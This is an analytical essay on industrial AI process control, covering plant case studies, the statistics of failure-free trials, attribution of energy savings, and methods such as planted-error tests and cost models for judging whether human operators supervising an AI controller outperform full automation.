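On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with two AI functions as standard, according to its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). One controls the process, and the other estimates quantities as a soft sensor does.

Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) gives more detail, though AI agents wrote the article and nobody reviewed it before publication. It says the control function runs in the same field controller as the plant's ordinary loops, and operators monitor it from their usual screens as they would a PID loop. The soft sensor runs on a separate station and displays how much each input contributed to its estimate.

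If that description is right, operators will have one less screen to learn. But a buyer should ask what happens to the ordinary loops in the same controller if the AI function crashes or takes too long to calculate. Operators could also come to trust the AI as much as a PID loop because the screens are familiar. Each plant still has to train the AI for its own process and collect its own evidence, since 35 successful days on one butadiene column are weak evidence that the AI will work on a different column.

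### Staying with advice

A plant can also stop at the third stage. Evonik, a German chemical company, described such a system in November 2026. Its Evonik Oxeno business uses AI to recommend how to run plants in Marl and Antwerp that separate 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from similar molecules. The recommendations appear on a dashboard, and operators make the final decision.

The engineers first built a conventional simulation from physical equations and laboratory data, and checked it against the real plant. They used it to simulate more than a million operating scenarios, then trained AI models to reproduce the results. The original simulation can take hours to calculate an answer, while the AI models give a recommendation within seconds. The simulated scenarios can include conditions that have rarely or never occurred at the plant, which avoids the lack of variation in the Trane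 records. But the AI models will also reproduce any errors in the simulation's equations.

Evonik reports that steam use per tonne of product fell by about 6% in the first applications, and it hopes for a reduction of 9% to 18% in the long term. Plants of this kind often run with a safety margin on purity, and the AI estimates how far operators can reduce that margin. The saving depends on whether operators trust the estimate enough to act on it, and on how often they can do so.

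If the best settings change only a few times a shift, an operator can enter them with little loss, and the plant avoids much of the testing that automatic control needs.

### What a trial without failures can prove

The 840 hours at ENEOS Materials are good evidence that the AI could control the column in ordinary conditions. They are much weaker evidence about rare failures. Suppose failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of none in *T* hours is then e^(−λ*T*). To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean trial, engineers set that chance to 5%:

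e^(−840λ) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 / 840 = 1 / 280 per hour

The 95% upper bound is therefore about one failure per 280 hours, or one every 12 days. The AI may have been far more reliable than that, but the trial alone cannot show this. One failure would have raised the bound to about one per 177 hours.

The next table shows how slowly the evidence grows. The last column gives the probability that an AI that fails once a year on average would complete the trial without a failure.

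| Operation without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that an AI failing once a year would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 35 days | One every 12 days | 91% |
| 6 months | One every 2 months | 61% |
| 1 year | One every 4 months | 37% |
| 4 years | One every 16 months | 2% |

The four years Sakura reported are therefore much more informative than the original trial. The bound of one failure every 16 months assumes that the column ran continuously with the same model. Shutdowns reduce the hours counted, and a new version of the model restarts the count unless engineers can show that it behaves like the old one.

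The assumption of a constant failure rate is also doubtful. Failures are more likely during start-ups, feed changes and instrument faults, so a month of steady operation may include few of the conditions that cause them. The first 35 days at Yokkaichi were all in winter. A better trial would deliberately include the difficult conditions, in simulation if they are dangerous, and report how many times each occurred.

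The result also depends on what counts as a failure. ENEOS Materials counted manual takeovers and off-specification product. A bad valve movement that another control loop corrected would not appear in either count.

No practical trial is long enough to measure the risk of rare, dangerous events. Showing with 95% confidence that an AI causes a serious accident less than once in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years of operation without such an accident. Protection against these events has to come from the safety instrumented system.

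### How much of the saving came from the AI

Plants usually make other improvements when they install a new AI system. Engineers repair sensors, tune the old controller and pay more attention to the process. The new system may also act more often than the operators did. The reported savings can include the effects of all these changes.

| Case | What the AI was compared with | Reported saving | What else could explain part of it |
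|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | The same sites before AI control | 12%, rising to about 30% | Weather, workload or equipment changes |
| Trane sites | An improved conventional controller on alternating days | 9% and 13% of energy | New rules for the number of chillers; compensation for a badly calibrated sensor |
| ENEOS Materials | Operators adjusting two valves by hand | 40% of the steam used to hold the level | More frequent, better coordinated valve movements |
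| Evonik Oxeno | Earlier operation, with safety margins | About 6% of steam per tonne | A smaller margin, which another accurate estimate might also have allowed |

The Trane result is the strongest of the four because the researchers had already improved the conventional controller and then ran both systems in similar conditions. Even there, the neural networks could not safely choose how many chillers to run, because they predicted only 15 minutes ahead and the chillers had to stay on or off for two hours. The engineers wrote separate rules for this choice, based on expert knowledge and past data, and a conventional controller could have used the same rules.

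Recalibrating the chiller's sensor might also have achieved part of the saving without AI. So might a simple rule that adjusted the cooling-tower water temperature setpoint to the weather, since the conventional controller kept it fixed. Luo and colleagues did not have time to test the parts of their system separately, so the 9% and 13% are savings for the whole system.

The comparison with manual control at ENEOS Materials does not show how much of the steam saving came from learning and how much from speed. Operators adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes, and one member of staff said that a person cannot operate both valves at the same time. Any automatic controller that coordinated the two might have saved some steam. Earlier attempts failed, which suggests that an ordinary controller would not have been enough, but a well-designed one would still have been a more informative comparison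 than manual operation.

A plant can separate these effects by adding one improvement at a time. The following results for the column are invented.

| Arrangement | Average steam use | Additional saving |
|---|---|---|
| Operators change the setpoints every 15 minutes | 10.0 t/h | – |
| Operators do the same after engineers repair sensors and retune the loops | 9.7 t/h | 0.3 t/h |
| A conventional program changes the setpoints every five minutes | 9.5 t/h | 0.2 t/h |
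| The AI changes the setpoints every five minutes | 9.2 t/h | 0.3 t/h |

The plant could have gone from 10.0 to 9.5 t/h without AI, so the AI itself saved only the remaining drop to 9.2 t/h, or about 3%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the full drop as an 8% saving, but the plant should compare the cost of buying and supervising the AI with the 3%.

A difference this small can take months to detect. Suppose daily steam use varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 t/h after engineers have adjusted for feed and weather. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 t/h at the usual 5% significance level, the plant would need to run the conventional program and the AI for about 44 days each. Alternating between them would take almost three months, about as long as each of the Trane tests.

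## Measuring whether human supervision improves on full automation

People supervised the AI in all the published plant trials, so we cannot tell from them how much the supervision contributed. To measure that, a plant has to compare how the same AI and automatic protections perform with and without an operator who can override the AI. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Counting overrides or hours spent at a screen does not measure this.

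### What to measure

A plant needs at least these five measures, shown here for the column.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of AI errors caught | Wrong setpoints the operator corrects in time, divided by all wrong setpoints |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | Good setpoints the operator replaces with worse ones, divided by all good setpoints |
| Time to detection | Minutes from the start of the fault to the operator's first action against it |
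| Time to recovery | Minutes from the start of the fault until the impurity is back on target |
| Workload | The operator's own rating, plus the other alarms and tasks left waiting |

In the first row, an error that the operator corrects only after off-specification product has reached the sales tank counts as missed.

Researchers cannot directly observe when an operator detects a fault, so they time actions instead. In the formaldehyde simulator, Amazu and colleagues used the simulator's logs to measure reaction, response and recovery times from the start of the fault. For the tank pressure fault, reaction time ended when the participant switched the nitrogen valve to manual, response time ended with the last adjustment of the valve, and recovery time ended when the low-pressure alarm cleared. A real control system records the same kinds of action, so a plant can collect these times without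 eye trackers.

Their overall performance grade would be less useful to a plant. For the two simpler faults, the fastest quarter of recoveries were graded optimal and the slowest half poor. About half the participants will always be graded poor on such a scale, even if all of them were fast enough. A fixed limit, such as the column's 12 minutes, avoids this.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort, their frustration and their own performance. A plant should also check what happened to the operator's other work, because someone who catches more AI errors by ignoring other alarms has shifted the risk to those alarms without reducing it.

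### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Many plants already have data on how often operators override the AI. The override rate alone is almost useless for judging supervision, as the example of two hypothetical plants shows.

| In 1,000 AI outputs | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 1 | 20 |
| Errors the operator overrode | 1 | 1 |
| Correct outputs the operator overrode | 0 | 0 |
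| Override rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Errors that got through | 0 | 19 |

The override rate alone does not show whether human supervision improves on full automation. A low rate can come from an attentive operator supervising a good model, or from an operator who approves nearly everything a poor model predicts. A high rate can come from a bad model or from an operator who distrusts a good one.

To tell the plants apart, engineers have to find out how many accepted outputs were wrong. They can do this with a random audit, like the one inspectors ran on unflagged parts. On the column, they would take an extra laboratory sample after each of a random selection of accepted setpoints. They can also check whether the laboratory residuals grow while the override rate falls, which probably means the operators are paying less attention.

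### When supervision costs more than it saves

The benefit of catching errors has to be weighed against the harm of overriding correct outputs. Suppose the column's AI makes 1,000 decisions, two of which are wrong, and each uncorrected error costs 50 units of money. An operator catches 60% of the errors but also overrides 1% of the correct outputs, and each of these overrides costs 2 units. The second column of figures repeats the calculation for a better AI that makes one error in 2,000 decisions. All the numbers are invented.

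| Expected cost per 1,000 decisions | 2 errors | 0.5 errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Full automation** | 2 × 50 = 100 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 |
| Supervised: errors missed | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 |
| Supervised: correct outputs overridden | about 10 × 2 = 20 | about 10 × 2 = 20 |
| **Supervised total, before labour** | 60 | 30 |

The operator saves 40 units with the first AI but adds 5 units of cost with the better AI, despite working just as well. Needless overrides cost the same as before, but there are fewer errors to catch. Supervision and full automation break even when the AI makes about 0.67 errors per 1,000 decisions, or one in 1,500.

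More generally, supervision lowers the expected cost if:

*p* × *c* × *E* > (1 − *p*) × *w* × *D* + *L*

Here *p* is the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of errors caught, and *E* is the cost of an error. *w* is the share of correct outputs overridden, *D* is the cost of each such override, and *L* is the labour cost per decision. At one decision every five minutes, 1,000 decisions take about three and a half days, so the saving of 40 units has to cover the operator's attention for that time. If the operator would be in the control room anyway, *L* should instead reflect the value of the other work displaced by supervising the AI.

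The result depends on the cost of an error and on how many errors the automatic checks remove first. If each error cost 5,000 units instead of 50, even the better AI would cost less supervised (about 1,020) than unsupervised (2,500). If the checks stop one of the first AI's two errors, full automation costs 50 and supervision 40, so the operator's benefit falls by three quarters. A plant that leaves the checks out of the automated case will greatly overstate its operators' value.

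Preventing needless overrides may be the cheapest improvement. If the operator with the better AI halved these overrides, for example by checking a second instrument before overriding, the cost with supervision would fall from 30 to 20, and supervision would again be worthwhile, not counting labour costs.

### Checks that fail together

Suppose an automatic check misses 10% of the AI's errors and the operator misses 40%. If their misses are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. That figure is too low if the check and the operator rely on the same thermometer, because a faulty reading can cause both to miss the same error.

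The next table uses invented numbers to show what happens to 1,000 AI errors. A faulty thermometer causes 80 of them. Its readings look normal and feed the AI, the automatic check and the operator's display, so neither the check nor the operator catches these errors. For the other 920, their chances of missing an error are independent.

| Cause of the AI error | Errors | Check misses | Operator misses | Both miss |
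|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared thermometer | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Anything else | 920 | 20 | 320 | 7 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 87 |

The check still misses 10% of errors and the operator 40%, but 8.7% get past both, more than twice the 4% found by multiplying the two rates. With two errors per 1,000 decisions, the column would have an undetected error about every 20 days instead of every 43. Training the operator would barely help, because of every 87 errors that get past both, 80 do not show up on the displays. A second thermometer or an extra laboratory sample would help much more.

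The operator and the automatic check can also fail on the same cases even when they rely on different instruments. An operator who sees that an output has passed the check may look at it less carefully, and some cases are difficult for both.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than people or AI alone, because the two made systematically different errors that cancelled out. These groups pooled several separate diagnoses. A column operator who starts from the soft sensor's estimate does not make a separate estimate, so a plant should not expect the same benefit.

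### Testing operators with planted errors

Real AI errors may be too rare or too well hidden for a plant to measure how many an operator catches. The plant can instead insert wrong predictions in cases where it knows the correct answer.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with practical tests of human oversight. With a checklist, an assessor might check whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. This costs little, but a plant can meet every item on the list even if its operators miss every error. In a practical test, assessors record whether people overseeing the AI for a set time detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. This costs more and requires more expertise, and the results may not carry over to another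 setting. Langer and colleagues suggest using a practical test when a checklist is inconclusive.

Testing with planted errors is safest in a simulator, where an error can be left uncorrected to show its full effect. Silent running is more realistic. In this method, an off-duty operator reviews the AI's setpoints for the live column and marks each one as acceptable or not, while the control system blocks all of them. The operator running the column should not see the planted errors, since a false estimate could lead to a real mistake.

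The errors in the test should include past incidents, known weaknesses of the model, drifts, and faults in shared instruments. If the test for the column left out the shared thermometer, only 7 of the 920 remaining errors would get past both checks, and the plant would report a miss rate of 0.8% instead of the true 8.7%. Most of the outputs in the test should be correct, because otherwise an operator could score well by rejecting everything.

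**Blinding.** Operators should know that the plant tests how they respond to wrong outputs, but not which outputs are wrong, how many there are or when the next one will come. The people who score the responses should not know which display or training each operator had. They should follow a rule written beforehand for doubtful cases, such as when an operator asks for a sample but does not change the setpoint.

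**Sample size.** Suppose 12 operators each work one simulated shift with five planted errors, and together they catch 48 of the 60. The catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 88%. If they caught 16 of only 20 errors, the rate would be the same, but the interval would run from about 58% to 92%. Both intervals assume that the cases are independent. Some operators are better than others, so the true uncertainty is larger, and it is better to add operators than to give the same few people more errors.

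The test also needs enough correct outputs to estimate how often operators override them. If they override 10 of 1,000 correct outputs, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%, which corresponds to a range of 10 to 36 units in the cost comparison.

The plant should set the pass criteria before the test and can derive them from the cost comparison. Suppose that, per 1,000 decisions, labour costs 30 units, needless overrides cost 20, and the AI makes two errors costing 50 each. Supervision then saves money only if operators catch more than half of the errors. To show this at the usual 5% significance level, they would have to catch at least 37 of the 60 planted errors. Operators with a true catch rate of 60% are good enough to make supervision worthwhile, but they would reach 37 less than half of the time. Planting about 150 errors would raise their chance of passing to 80%.

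The plant can then run the same cases through the AI and its automatic checks with no operator, and through operators with no AI. These two comparisons show whether its operators improve on the alternatives, which measuring the operators' performance alone would not.

Langer and colleagues consider it an open question how often to repeat such tests, for example after each AI update or change of staff. They also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always justify its choice afterwards.

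### Long shifts and errors nobody imagined

About one output in 18 is wrong in the test with 12 operators, compared with one in 500 on the real column. Operators who have just found an error are likely to look harder for the next one, so they probably catch a larger share of errors in the test than they would on an ordinary night. Planting 60 errors at the real rate would take 30,000 decisions, or 104 days of continuous operation.

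A test with an error every hour and a half also cannot reproduce the long, uneventful monitoring that people do badly. A plant can come closer by inserting one error a week during ordinary silent running. Collecting 60 errors would take more than a year, but the operator would have little reason to expect any of them when they occurred.

The benefit of supervision is harder to measure for rare events, because engineers can plant only the errors they have thought of, and the most important errors may be ones nobody has imagined. Participants in a simulator also know that no real accident can happen. A high score is therefore good evidence that supervisors can handle familiar faults, but weak evidence that they can handle a new one.

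A test is more convincing when experienced crews perform realistic tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested whether more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. Because they considered the existing evidence weak for complex work, they had licensed nuclear crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator.

### Experiments with people, AI and both

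*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports each comparison as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

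One of the experiments shows both effects with the same type of interface and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the hotel task, people performed close to chance and could not tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

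The experiments mostly used AI from before the spread of chatbots, so the result could have been out of date. In October 2026 the same researchers published a new analysis of generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They had AI agents find the studies and extract the data, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. As in the earlier analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

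The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most of the studies never measured the AI by itself. The human audits of the agents' work were also small, covering 30 papers for each step. A second AI from a different model family largely agreed with the first, but the researchers caution that different models may make similar errors, so both could be wrong even when they agree.

Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, but it fits the way plants already divide work. A PID loop moves the valve while the operator decides whether to trust the instruments. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, however, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to advisory mode.

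Neither analysis shows whether supervision would help in a particular plant. The 2026 one excluded simple predictive models, and therefore most soft sensors. Both combine very different tasks, and the results vary widely around the averages. Most importantly, a measure such as accuracy counts every mistake equally. In the invented cost comparison, the first AI is right 99.8% of the time without an operator. With one, the share of correct outcomes falls to 98.9%, because the operator spoils about ten good outputs while correcting 1.2 bad ones. An experiment that measured accuracy would record a decline, although the expected cost fell by 40%.

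Studies of industrial control rooms seldom compare human supervision of an AI with full automation. The formaldehyde experiments tested people with and without AI advice but had no condition in which the AI acted alone. Such a condition would have been possible for the two tank faults. In the cooling scenario, the software could at most have kept the reactor from overheating, because the repair needed a field operator.

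The evidence from power grids has a similar gap. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that offers control-room operators several plans for relieving congestion. The operator keeps full control, so results from using the tool cannot show how the AI would perform alone. The paper also states that the field still needs ways to measure the AI's uncertainty, robustness and reliability.

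A plant therefore has to make the comparison itself. It could run the planted errors through all three arrangements and compare costs instead of accuracy.

### The argument for full automation

The simplest argument for automation is speed. In the earlier timing example, a bad reflux setpoint did harm in 12 minutes. An operator took 14 minutes to correct it, while an automatic switch to the fallback controller took 5. Speed is decisive for fast faults that an automatic check can recognise, but not for slow ones. A soft sensor that drifts over a month leaves a person plenty of time to respond, and a faster response doesn't help until the drift has been detected.

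An automatic system also applies the same rule at all hours and on every shift, but it repeats its mistakes just as consistently. A soft sensor that reads 0.05 points too low repeats that error 1,440 times a day, and a controller acts on it every time. Five crews with different habits are more likely to include someone who doubts the reading.

The most serious argument against human supervision is that supervisors make a good AI's decisions worse. Some are inattentive, and others intervene too much. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, lists cases in medicine, baggage screening and face matching in which people using AI did worse than the AI alone. According to the article, this happens because people want to contribute to decisions they are responsible for, underestimate the AI's accuracy, and trust human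 judgement more than a machine's. As the cost comparison showed, the problem gets worse as AI becomes more reliable, because a larger share of the overrides are mistakes.

The article still argues against removing people, partly because the system could then never outperform the AI. It suggests that an AI could decide alone when it is confident and refer uncertain cases to a person. On the column, that would reduce needless overrides, but the AI's confidence is unreliable in conditions it was not trained on. An independent check, such as how far current conditions are from the training data, should therefore also be able to refer cases to the operator.

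Humans can also supervise a system after the fact. Gaube and colleagues distinguish an overseer who corrects single outputs from one who studies the system's behaviour over days or weeks and has it retrained or redesigned. For example, an engineer could review the residuals of a fully automated column every week. The review would come too late to save a tank of product that was already spoiled, but the engineer could stop a drift before it spoiled more. Periodic review may be the only supervision worth paying for where the harm is small and reversible.

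### The argument for human supervision

People can deal with situations nobody planned for. An AI that controls two valves cannot repair a pump, call a supplier or decide that the whole unit should stop because something smells wrong. In the formaldehyde experiments, the AI advised calling the supervisor about the cooling fault.

An alarm can summon people when they are needed, so faults that trigger one do not require anyone to watch the process continuously. But the operators at Texas City and Buncefield faced faults that did not trigger an alarm. Bainbridge also pointed out that someone who arrives in the middle of an emergency has to work out what the process has been doing. Being present does not guarantee success either, since the crew at Texas City was there throughout and did not prevent the accident.

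Operators also know things that the AI does not, such as which thermometer a technician is recalibrating. A plant can close some of the gaps that it knows about, for example by connecting its work permits to the control system so that the soft sensor stops using an instrument under maintenance. A plant's override records show how much the operators' extra knowledge matters there. If 15 of 20 justified overrides in a year relied on information the AI lacked, the plant would lose a lot by removing the operator. If none did, that knowledge is a weak argument for keeping the operator.

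The argument from accountability does not depend on who makes fewer mistakes. Söffker and Shyshova observe in *Reliability or Ethics* that designers usually give people the final decision for legal, safety or moral reasons. They question whether that is appropriate when the machine is known to be more reliable. A company cannot discipline a neural network, and injured workers or their families will want a person to explain what happened.

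Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that designers or managers caused. For example, a distillation column operator could be blamed for a bad reflux setpoint that nobody could have corrected in time. The engineer who set the AI's limits and the manager who approved automatic control would have had months to test whether an operator could respond in time, and both can be held accountable even if no one is supervising the system.
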